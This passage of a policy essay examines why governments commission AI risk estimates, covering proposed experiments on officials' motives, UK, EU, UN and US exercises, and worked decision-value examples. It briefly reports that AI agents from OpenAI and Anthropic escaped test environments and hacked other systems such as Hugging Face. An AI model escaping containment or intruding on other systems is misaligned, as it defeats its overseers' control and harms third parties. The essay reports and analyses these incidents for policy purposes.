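Every offer should state how accurate the estimate is, so that officials don't choose the famous panel just because they guess it is more accurate. This may not be enough, because the halo effect could lead them to believe that anyway. Researchers should also ask officials how accurate they expected each estimate to be, and check whether those who expected equal accuracy still prefer the famous panel.

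The view that officials want risk estimates for decisions would lose support if they chose estimates that couldn't cross their thresholds for action as often as estimates that could. It would also lose support if they chose estimates that arrived too late for the decision as often as timely ones.

To test for ambiguity aversion, researchers should look at how officials respond to confidential estimates whose possible findings all fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Such estimates can't change the decision or be used in public argument. If officials refused them, or liked a version with a range as much as a single figure, that would count against ambiguity aversion as a motive. The version with a range also includes the single figure, so an official who rejects it in favor of the figure alone is choosing to know less, or perhaps just wants less to read.

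The idea that policymakers want estimates for legitimacy would lose support if neither a famous panel nor control over publication made an offer more attractive to them. It would be especially revealing if they preferred to decide about publication after reading the result, because that right is useful mainly to someone who might want to hide the answer.

The test for strategic delay would ask officials to compare two equally accurate studies, one that arrives before the decision and one that takes eighteen months. A random half of the officials would first read that the safeguard divides their minister's party. If they didn't favor the slow study more than the other half did, that would count against strategic delay.

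After the six choices, each official would read a finding randomly chosen to support or contradict her original leaning. She would then say whether she would adopt the safeguard, publish the finding or order another study. Ordering another study only when the finding contradicted her leaning would suggest that she wanted support for her view, although she might simply doubt the finding.

*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2026) describes a planned study of why policymakers lose interest in experiments after disappointing results. In the researchers' earlier work, policymakers who saw such results became less interested in funding more experiments. In the new study, some US state officials will see only the disappointing results of a savings experiment, others will also read why the experiment is reliable, and a control group will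 see neither. If the explanation restores officials' interest, they probably distrusted the experiment, but if it doesn't, they may dislike evaluations that bring bad news. The researchers will also ask how much the officials fear press criticism, budget cuts and damage to their own reputations.

The AI version should copy this reassurance but use a larger sample. Briscese and List hope for 100 to 300 officials in three groups, a sample small enough to miss a moderate difference between the groups.

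### Whom to ask, and for what stakes

A reasonable target would be about 400 officials, each making six choices. If the choices were roughly independent, researchers could measure the effect of a feature with two versions, such as the author's fame, to within about 3 percentage points, and compare two halves of the sample to within about 6. For comparison, local officials in the American study were 8.9 points more likely to recommend a programme when the politics were favourable than when they were unfavourable. Researchers should say in advance how small an effect they will treat as no effect.

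Finding the right 400 people would be harder. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 local government employees and heard from 0.7% of them, of whom only 2.5% were elected. People who answer such emails may be unusually fond of research. According to a World Bank presentation, the 156 policy professionals in the experiment on local experts were instead recruited at five workshops. For a study on AI, researchers could approach officials through the departments responsible for technology, security, health and emergency planning. They should ensure that at least half of the sample has personally commissioned expert advice, and report those officials' choices separately.

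Officials give up nothing when they make hypothetical choices, so at least one choice should be real. Briscese and List will let each official divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes, a free evaluation of a programme of her choice and a $1,000 donation to charity. An AI experiment could offer the winner's department a real estimate on a question the department chose, with the features the winner had picked.

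Researchers often ask participants for many choices and carry out one at random, but this could hide ambiguity aversion. A participant facing several ambiguous bets can choose so that good luck on one offsets bad luck on another. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) found that about half of ambiguity-averse participants seemed to hedge across their choices in this way. It would be safer to tell each official beforehand which one choice will be carried out.

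Even a large experiment would show only how officials behave on average, and perhaps only when academics are watching. It couldn't show why a particular minister appointed a particular panel, but it could give an observer a better estimate of the minister's motive than even odds before she reads the minister's record.

### The hardest pairs to separate

Ambiguity aversion and blame avoidance are very hard to separate, because both can make an official want a firm figure from someone they trust. In a small experiment, Trautmann and colleagues asked 41 students to choose between an imaginary bet at known odds and a slightly more generous one at unknown odds. Half of the students who stayed anonymous chose the known odds, compared with 79% of those who had to give their names and expected that an economist might ask them to explain their choice.

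The AI experiment could do the same by telling a random half of the officials that a colleague will question them about their choices. If the single figure were popular only in that half, fear of blame would be the better explanation. But officials with years of practice preparing for hostile questions may prepare for them even when they expect none. Documents help even less, because a confidential estimate would suit either motive.

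Strategic delay and sensible waiting can also produce identical records, with the same panel, deadline and postponed vote. They differ only in what the minister expects to learn, which she may not have considered. The best available test is to have her write down, before the panel starts work, which finding would lead her to act. If she can't name one, she has no good reason to delay the decision for the panel. If she names one and the panel reports it, what she does next will be much better evidence of her motive than anything she said when she appointed the panel.

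## Recent official AI risk exercises put to the tests

A European Union law ties some findings about AI risk to official action. Most recent British, American and international exercises leave officials free to do as they like with the findings. Such an exercise can still help somebody decide, but it is harder to tell from its record why officials wanted it.

### Five futures without odds

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* with help from the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It wrote the paper for policy teams in every British department, rather than to answer one minister's question about a particular decision.

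An earlier set of scenarios did have a specific event to inform. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that experts developed and reviewed them quickly to feed into the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The public didn't see them until April 2025, 17 months after the summit, so someone who knew only the publication date might wrongly conclude that nobody had wanted them for a decision.

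To build that first set, the office picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how safe it is, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 set adds a sixth uncertainty, about jobs, but keeps the same basic method. Nobody chose the futures for being likely, so a reader can't assume that each has a one-in-five chance.

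The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope, but its summary often uses words to estimate the likelihood of single trends. By 2030 AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously, and the market for the most advanced models "is expected to remain highly concentrated". The wording is vaguest for the most serious claim, that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". A minister deciding whether to intervene would most want to know how likely those harms are.

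No scenario comes with a trigger. The nearest thing is in a list of exercises for departments, reproduced in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The exercises include asking how policy teams would know which future was arriving and what they would have to measure to find out. A department that answered this and tied a plan to the measurement would have written its own trigger.

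Policymakers can make some choices using scenarios without probabilities. Suppose a department can spend 1 to protect a payment system against a loss of 500 that would happen only in the "Take-Off" future. Its action threshold is a 0.2% chance of that future. Anyone who takes that future seriously will probably put its chance higher, so the department can go ahead without an estimate. If the protection cost 50, the threshold would be 10%, and the department would need the probability that the office declined to give.

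The scenarios do little to relieve ambiguity aversion. An official who wanted a firm probability gets five incompatible futures and no way to judge which is most likely, and the office deliberately left largely benign futures out of the first set. The scenarios would also be hard to use as evidence for a policy a minister had already chosen, because both sets assume that the UK government does nothing new.

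The record gives moderate support to the view that the staff who write plans want the scenarios to improve those plans. It gives very little support to the idea that ministers use them to decide how strictly to regulate AI. The strongest contrary reading is that leaving out the odds protects the office from getting them wrong and departments from being accused of ignoring a danger that the government's own scientists called likely. The office reports that departments have used the first set to test policies, but its foreword and summary name no policy that changed as a result. A short list of such changes would be better evidence than "regular demand".

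### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Five months after the scenarios came out, a committee of MPs found that Britain had no agreed way to act on a risk estimate even if it had one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements, the first being that acceptable harm and risk thresholds are undefined. The committee wants the government to set these, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament. That division of labour is sensible because setting a threshold is partly a political judgment.

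Two other gaps may matter more to the value of an estimate. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so the AI Security Institute can test models only when companies let it. The government also has no power to restrict or halt a model's release. If the Institute concluded that an unreleased model carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the minister had announced a threshold of 2%, she could appeal to the company or ask Parliament for new powers, but she could not stop the release herself.

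The government had been unsure for months about what powers it wanted. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to ask what assessment the government had made of the incident and whether it was considering new statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

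An undecided government gains most from a good estimate, but a better probability for one risk won't help ministers who can't agree on which risks to regulate. A government that wanted to put off the choice would also write "under consideration", and neither letter contains a finding or a date that would end the consideration.

### A letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs two passages from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. Byrne (2026), the business committee chair who was questioning him, includes the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It gave no probability in this passage, and its wording is consistent with either a 5% or a 60% chance.

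Burnham responded the same day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also called for international agreement on four guardrails: control over AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

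The dates make it unlikely that the letter caused all this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to him on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. On Monday he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. A government doesn't usually design a Cabinet committee and an international negotiating position overnight. Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter, which suggests that he wanted other people to read it.

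The best contrary reading is that the letter could be a public record of private advice that did change Burnham's mind. He had been talking to the institute for several days, and he told MPs that his intervention had come from the institute, the companies and other leaders. Earlier drafts of the announcement would show whether that advice changed his mind, if anyone released them.

Another passage was more useful for choosing a policy. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If nobody can show that the companies' safety techniques will keep working, a minister has a stronger case for independent checks, which are one of Burnham's four guardrails.

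Burnham also told MPs that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise in reports could reflect better detection, or greater alertness after the recent attack on the work and pensions ministry, rather than more attacks. Still, MPs could grasp the statistic more easily than "highly uncertain", and it probably did as much as the letter to make the speech persuasive.

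The domestic measures were narrower than the warning. The government promised to pass a bill that toughens cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but it announced no binding limits on AI developers. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, although that is when he hopes to have his compact. In its announcements, the government named no finding that would lead it to restrict a model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, at least discusses what evidence would help governments track how far AI has taken over AI research, which is a step towards a rule for when to restrict a model.

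The letter is strong evidence of legitimating use, and there is moderate evidence that the institute's advice shaped the policy. The legitimating use seems respectable here, because Burnham was asking other countries to accept limits on a valuable technology and owed them and the public a reason that didn't rest on his word alone.

### Two international reviews

The governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* wanted a shared account of the science and did not authorize its writers to recommend policy. The UN's panel has a similar mandate. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, to produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. Nearly 200 countries would have been very unlikely to agree on a panel that told them what to do.

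Each review was meant to inform a meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in early February, about two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

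Five days is enough time to add a paragraph to a speech, but most delegations would have settled their positions before then. The panel describes its report as a "common scientific starting point for discussion", and the timetable allowed for little more than that. It is also hard to say what a delegate could have decided differently after reading the report, because the meeting was for dialogue rather than for choosing between options.

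Neither review bases its argument on a probability of catastrophe. The UN panel's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe disagreement among experts without saying who is right. Rough writes that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A single figure from either body would have hidden that disagreement.

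No finding in either review obliges any government to act. We can infer little from this about the scientists, who could not have bound governments, and only slightly more about the governments, which could have promised, for example, to meet again within a month if the panel found that safeguards were failing. The panel did find something close to that, but the next dialogue is ten months later.

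These reviews have most clearly influenced other documents. California's experts relied on the *International AI Safety Report* in the study that preceded the state's 2025 law, and the Government Office for Science cites the 2026 edition in its scenarios. This resembles the slow "enlightenment" that Carol Weiss described. It also means that official documents that seem to confirm one another may be repeating the same evidence, so a minister who reads three of them learns less than she would from three independent studies. The people overlap too, since Bengio also co-signed the message that accompanied the UN panel's report.

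There is only weak evidence that governments commissioned either review to help with a particular decision. There is stronger evidence that they wanted a common set of facts to argue from, which is a legitimate public purpose and doesn't require a threshold.

The strongest contrary reading is that an annual review gives governments a respectable excuse to delay at any time, because another report is always coming. In the earlier safeguard example, the minister did well to wait a year for a new study. If the next report only summarises research that she could already have read, she loses about 1 by waiting ten months for it and gains nothing. The panel plans to publish briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, which weakens the excuse. A government that wanted to stall could also have found another excuse without the UN's reports.

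### European risk assessments with legal consequences

European Union legislators required companies to produce AI risk estimates. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

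The code applies to four risks in particular: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs it must estimate the probability and severity of each, though it may use words such as "unlikely" instead of figures. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on combined forecasts from several sources. European officials therefore receive forecasts of AI progress from companies, though they never asked a panel for one.

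Some findings have consequences that the EU wrote down in advance.

| Finding | Consequence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations | The law presumes a systemic risk, so the developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties | The developer, which may contest the presumption |
| A risk fails the company's own test of acceptability | Under the code, the company must reduce the risk before it goes ahead | The company |
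| A Commission evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | The Commission may demand measures to reduce the risk | The Commission |

The computing rule is the clearest trigger because anyone with the company's records can check it without first having to agree with others about the future. But it doesn't estimate harm, so a small model with dangerous skills can fall below the threshold while a large, harmless one falls above it. The Commission's power is closer to a decision based on risk, but the rule says the Commission "may" act, so politics can influence whether it does.

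The Commission has had real enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which gives its directors a strong reason to read the risk assessment.

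In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission is reacting to these incidents, and no company's forecast seems to have prompted it. The law may not cover the incidents, however. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue its research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the law attaches consequences to the assessment of models on sale but not to some of the most alarming behaviour in the laboratory.

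Of these exercises, the European one gives the strongest support to the view that policymakers want risk estimates for decisions. The people who receive the estimates have specific legal powers to act on them, and companies send most of the detail to the Commission privately, where it can do little to reassure the public.

A sceptic would answer that each company chooses its own risk levels and its own test of acceptability, so the easiest way to comply is to set a test it will pass and document it at length. If a catastrophe happened, the company and the Commission could both cite that documentation in their defence. This objection is serious for the code but less so for the law, since the Commission can run its own evaluation and disagree. It will look much weaker if the Commission ever restricts a model because of an assessment, before anything has gone wrong.

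### The State Department's contractor

In the autumn of 2022, before most politicians had shown any interest in AI risk, the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation hired a small company, Gladstone AI, to study the dangers of weaponised and uncontrollable AI. Gladstone published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024, after talking to more than 200 people. TIME reported that the contract was worth $250,000.

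The timing makes blame avoidance an unlikely motive. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so when the bureau was arranging the work, hardly any voters would have blamed it for neglecting AI. But no decision seems to have depended on the report either. The Biden administration issued its main executive order on AI in October 2023, months before Gladstone published the report, though officials may have heard some of the findings earlier.

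Gladstone did ask staff at AI companies for informal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, according to CNN. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that they were probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, but this barely helps to choose between the estimates. The lowest estimate implied a 96% chance of no incident and the highest implied an 80% chance, so the outcome favours the lowest over the highest by only 1.2 to 1.

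Gladstone's main proposal was itself a trigger. Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a new federal agency would set the limit. The State Department had not promised to act on the findings, and it said that they did not represent the government's views. Congress has not created the agency. The bureau that commissioned the report could not have created it either, however accurate the analysis, because the bureau works on treaties and weapons proliferation and has no power to license American companies.

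Most likely, a bureau responsible for dangerous technologies wanted to learn about a new one. This supports the view that officials wanted information, but it is only weak evidence that anyone needed an estimate to make a decision. The strongest opposing explanation is that the bureau hired outsiders so it could raise drastic ideas and disown them if they were poorly received. The disclaimer is consistent with this, but government agencies put similar disclaimers on much of the work they contract out, including work they later use.

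### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to start forecasting. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had included an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" in the compromise text of the annual defence authorisation act, which was due for passage. The full provision, available in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set the committee up.

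The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) over several time horizons. It must also assess what America's adversaries might do with AI, write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, and set measurable goals to support decisions about budgets. The law doesn't require it to give probabilities.

The committee's membership is the best evidence that Congress wanted the work to affect decisions. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the law names eleven other senior posts, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the official in charge of the budget. The US intelligence agencies' forecasting projects failed partly because no office would take responsibility for them, but here the people who receive the forecasts already control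 much of the money and many of the forces.

The timetable is reasonable too. The committee's findings go to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public. That is too late to shape the budget request the president normally sends in early February, but in time for Congress's work on the next defence bill and for the following year's budget, which the Pentagon will draft during 2027. The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027.

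The law specifies no finding that would require the Pentagon to delay a system, move money or strengthen human control over weapons. Such a requirement would be hard to write because the law never defines AGI. According to Lawfare, an earlier version defined it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, two generals could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

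This record gives the decision motive moderate support, though the committee's findings could strengthen or weaken that support when they appear. On a less flattering view, officials this senior may leave the work to their staff and meet four times a year to approve it, and a mandate that runs from brain-inspired computer chips to military doctrine is broad enough to suit any purpose. Getting the provision into law was also fairly easy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and that this one carried nearly two dozen provisions on AI. A member of Congress could add a committee on AGI without winning a separate vote on it. Since the Pentagon had to take part, the committee's existence shows what Congress wanted but not what the generals want.

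The rest of the government has not waited for the committee. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The committee's job is to plan for military use of AI, so the White House did not strictly need its findings. Still, the order shows that a scheduled forecast can do little to delay a decision that politicians want to make now.

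### Proposals to give assessments legal force

Two proposals from Anthropic would go further than anything in American federal law, and they would create very different demands for estimates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

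The trigger for the waiting period doesn't depend on anyone's probability of catastrophe. Officials would only have to decide whether one model was much stronger than another, which is difficult but concerns the present. The wait would have option value if evaluators could finish useful tests in that time and the government could then act on a bad result. Amodei's plan includes both the tests and the power to block. Without that power, the government would learn of the danger a few weeks early but couldn't stop the company from going ahead.

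On 16 October 2026, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill's harder test, as The Next Web described it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

The word "imminent" greatly narrows the standard in that sentence. In the safeguard example, the higher of the minister's two figures was a 5% chance of catastrophe over ten years. Spread evenly, that is about one in 800 over the next three months. The safeguard would be well worth its cost, but a judge would have trouble calling the catastrophe imminent. A danger that builds slowly, or becomes visible only shortly before it is too late to stop, might never meet the standard.

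Much would also depend on how judges read "risk". If the government had to show only that a model probably carried a 5% chance of disaster, good evidence from tests might be enough. If it had to show that disaster was more likely than not, the law would in effect let it act only when the chance of disaster was above 50%. That threshold is right only if wrongly blocking a model does as much harm as rightly blocking one does good, which hardly anybody believes when the risk is a catastrophe.

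The standard has some merit, because a government that blocks a company's product should have to show its reasons to somebody independent. This would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that officials shouldn't restrict people's freedom on a hunch. A lawyer could do little with a survey in which the answers differ 250-fold, but could use records of dangerous behaviour, repeated tests and a witness who can explain them under cross-examination. Officials would therefore ask experts for evidence about particular models, and would probably lose interest in estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century.

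The strongest objection to both proposals concerns Anthropic's motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. A rich laboratory can afford assessments that would put a smaller rival out of business, and a court standard that the government can rarely meet would let Anthropic support regulation at little risk to its own products. The charge fits the November plan less well than the October bill, because a power to block risky training would fall first on the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Even so, legislators shouldn't let a company set the difficulty of a test it would have to pass.

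## Where forecasting effort should go under each motive

A forecasting team with spare money can make its estimates more accurate or make officials more likely to act on them. American intelligence agencies worked hard on accuracy for a decade but did little to get officials to act on their estimates. The safeguard example suggests that they should have put use ahead of accuracy.

### Accuracy or use

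A study that is right 75% of the time is worth 1.875 to a minister who is certain to follow it, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 3.45. If she has only a 20% chance of following the finding, and otherwise adopts the safeguard whatever the study finds, the extra accuracy is worth a fifth of the difference, or 0.32. Keeping accuracy at 75% and raising the chance that she follows the finding from 20% to 50% is worth 0.56.

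If q is the study's accuracy, u is the chance that she uses it and q is above about 57%, then

value = u × (10.5q − 6)

| Chance of use | 60% accurate | 75% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.94 | 1.73 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 1.50 | 2.76 |

If both improvements take the same effort, those 15 extra points of accuracy are worth more than 30 extra points of use only when the chance of use is already above about 36%. Even at 20% use, one point of accuracy is worth slightly more than one point of use (0.021 against 0.019), so the case for working on use depends on 30 points of use being no harder to gain than 15 points of accuracy.

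That is probably true where officials hardly use forecasts. The session for Brazilian mayors raised the use of tax reminders by about 10 percentage points, though reminders are much easier to adopt than AI rules. Accuracy can be expensive to improve, as the American agencies' small gains over their own analysts suggest. Nobody has measured what either kind of improvement costs for AI risk forecasts.

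A team that has the resources to both improve accuracy and get policymakers to listen should do both. Together they raise the study's value by 1.35, more than the 0.88 sum of their separate gains, because better accuracy is worth more to a policymaker who listens.

Persuasion can also do harm. A minister who understands that a study is right only 55% of the time will ignore it. If a skilful presenter talked her into following it anyway, she would lose about 0.2.

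### Officials with a choice to make

If an official wants to decide well, the team should start with her options and deadline, then look for the uncertainty that could change her choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the designers of the US intelligence agencies' forecasting contests instead chose questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. The memo recommends that officials help write the questions, that forecasts go into the briefings they already receive, and that somebody later review how the forecasts influenced decisions. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave similar advice at the Harvard Kennedy School event, saying researchers should begin with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

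The first of these proposals carries a risk, because an official who helps write a question can steer it away from an answer she would dislike. The review of past decisions deserves funding first, because it would give funders an estimate of u, which they now have to guess.

Some of the most useful estimates are of the size of the loss rather than the probability of catastrophe. The minister's action threshold depends on that size, which analysts can estimate separately. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If such an exercise put the loss at 250 instead of 1,000, the minister's threshold would rise from 2% to 8%. Both of her risk estimates, 0.5% and 5%, would then be too low to justify the safeguard,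 and she could cancel the study of the probability.

She may also be unsure how well the safeguard works. Suppose it is equally likely to remove 90% or 10% of the risk, so it still removes half on average. Learning which is true would be worth 3.85 to her, nearly as much as the 4.5 from learning the true level of risk. If engineers can test the safeguard within months, while forecasters argue about the level of risk for years, the money should go to the engineers first.

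Conditional policy forecasts are attractive for this reason, but they are easy to get wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so a correct answer could make them look responsible for a slump they inherited.

Laws on AI have the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance of alarming AI incidents in the next year. With no new law, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if they happen and 0.5% if they don't, and a licensing law would halve either figure. Parliament has a 90% chance of passing the law after such incidents and a 10% chance otherwise. A perfect forecaster would put the risk at about 2.3% if parliament passes the law and 0.95% if it doesn't. A minister who took that difference as the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubles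 the danger. The team should instead ask how much the law would change the risk if the incidents happen, and how much if they don't.

The team should then work backwards from the day the minister has to choose. Her officials need time to question the estimate and get it through clearance, so a team with six months should probably deliver a rough version after three. If every plausible figure in the rough version falls on the same side of her threshold, the team can spend the remaining three months' money on another question.

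### Officials who dislike not knowing

An official who is uneasy about conflicting risk estimates would welcome a single figure. If a team can't honestly supply one, it should give her the whole range and explain why people at each end believe what they do. Climate negotiators moved furthest towards the models' forecasts when they could see how much the models disagreed. The team can then help her find a policy that works reasonably well across the range.

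The Mila guide takes this approach. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* explains that AI offers little history to draw on, that the models change quickly, and that they don't always behave in use as they did in tests. Experts may know that a model can help with a cyberattack but not how many more attacks to expect. The guide therefore focuses more on society's weak points.

Weak points are often easier to measure than probabilities. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A survey could go further and count how many hospitals or payment firms depend on the same AI system. A minister could then see where one failure would do the most damage, and she could use the results whatever she believed about the chance of an attack.

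Suppose that, besides the safeguard, the minister could pay 3 for backup systems that cut the loss from a catastrophe by 30%.

| Measure | Expected cost if the risk is 0.5% | Expected cost if the risk is 5% | Average over both | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 23 | 15 |
| Safeguard | 12.5 | 35 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Backup systems | 6.5 | 38 | 19.1 | 3 |

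The backup systems are never the best choice for somebody who knows the true risk, but they are never far from it. They also reduce the value to the minister of learning the true risk from 4.5 to 2.1. The study that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because she can do no better than buy the backup systems whatever it finds. Money spent on designing such a measure could therefore do more good than money spent on narrowing the range.

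These numbers are invented. The approach is also limited, because backup systems help a hospital survive a cyberattack but would do little for anyone if humans lost control of AI altogether. For the gravest dangers, there may be no cheap measure that works across the range, in which case the minister would again have to choose between groups of experts who disagree.

### Officials who need to show their reasons

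A minister who wants an estimate to justify a policy needs critics to accept it as fair. The forecasting team should therefore spend its money on independence, an open method and broad membership. It should publish its assumptions so that an opponent can change one and see how the estimate changes. It should include both worried and sceptical experts, partly because a sceptic who has signed a report can't easily dismiss it later.

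A large mixed panel may be less accurate than three excellent forecasters. For this purpose that is acceptable, as long as the panel's estimate is good enough not to mislead the people who rely on it. Beyond that, a funder should pay for more accuracy only if it could change somebody's choice or answer a serious criticism. In the blame example, the minister would have gained nothing more from her famous panel if its members had been better forecasters.

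An outside donor should hesitate before paying for such a panel. The public gained 1.5 when the panel led the minister to keep the safeguard, but lost 1.5 when she used a panel as a substitute for it. A donor who can't tell which will happen has no reason to expect any benefit. The donor can make a benefit more likely by insisting that the panel register its questions before it starts and publish its answers whatever they are, and that the minister say in advance how she will act on them.

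### Officials who would rather wait

When a minister may be stalling, the chance that matters most is the chance that she will act on bad news. Suppose she puts off the safeguard for a year to wait for the 75% accurate study, and then adopts it with probability f if the study points to the higher risk. Her expected cost is

23 − 2.59f

Adopting the safeguard today costs 21.5, so waiting is better only if f is above about 58%. If f is 50%, the study leaves the country worse off than no study would, because it gives her a reason to put off a safeguard she may never adopt. Raising f from 50% to 90% is worth about 1.0, while raising the study's accuracy to 90% without changing f is worth about 0.7.

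A deadline and a default can raise f. The minister might announce that the safeguard will take effect in a year unless the panel finds by then that the lower risk is more likely. If the panel were late, the safeguard would take effect, so opponents of the safeguard would want the panel to finish on time, and the companies would have a reason to hand over their data. A binding trigger can raise f further.

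Humanitarian agencies have used triggers of this kind for about a decade, in what is called forecast-based financing or anticipatory action. Aid after a flood usually arrives months late, because agencies must first confirm the damage, raise the money and decide who should get it. Under forecast-based financing, they agree on the plan and the funding in advance, then release the aid when a weather forecast triggers it.

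The United Nations tried this on a large scale along Bangladesh's Jamuna River in July 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers. The first was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance of a flood of a size expected about once in five years. This trigger was met on 4 July, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning poor households to check their details. The second was a forecast, five days ahead, that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This trigger was met on 11 July and released money that a UN emergency fund had already set aside.

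The WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to each of 23,434 households. More than half got it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main measuring station. On average, the money arrived a week before the water peaked in each household's area. After the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists that had no active account with the only mobile payment company the WFP used. The households that got the cash were more likely to move people and animals to safety and to buy food before the flood. They were also 62% less likely to report later that they had gone a whole day without eating. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction.

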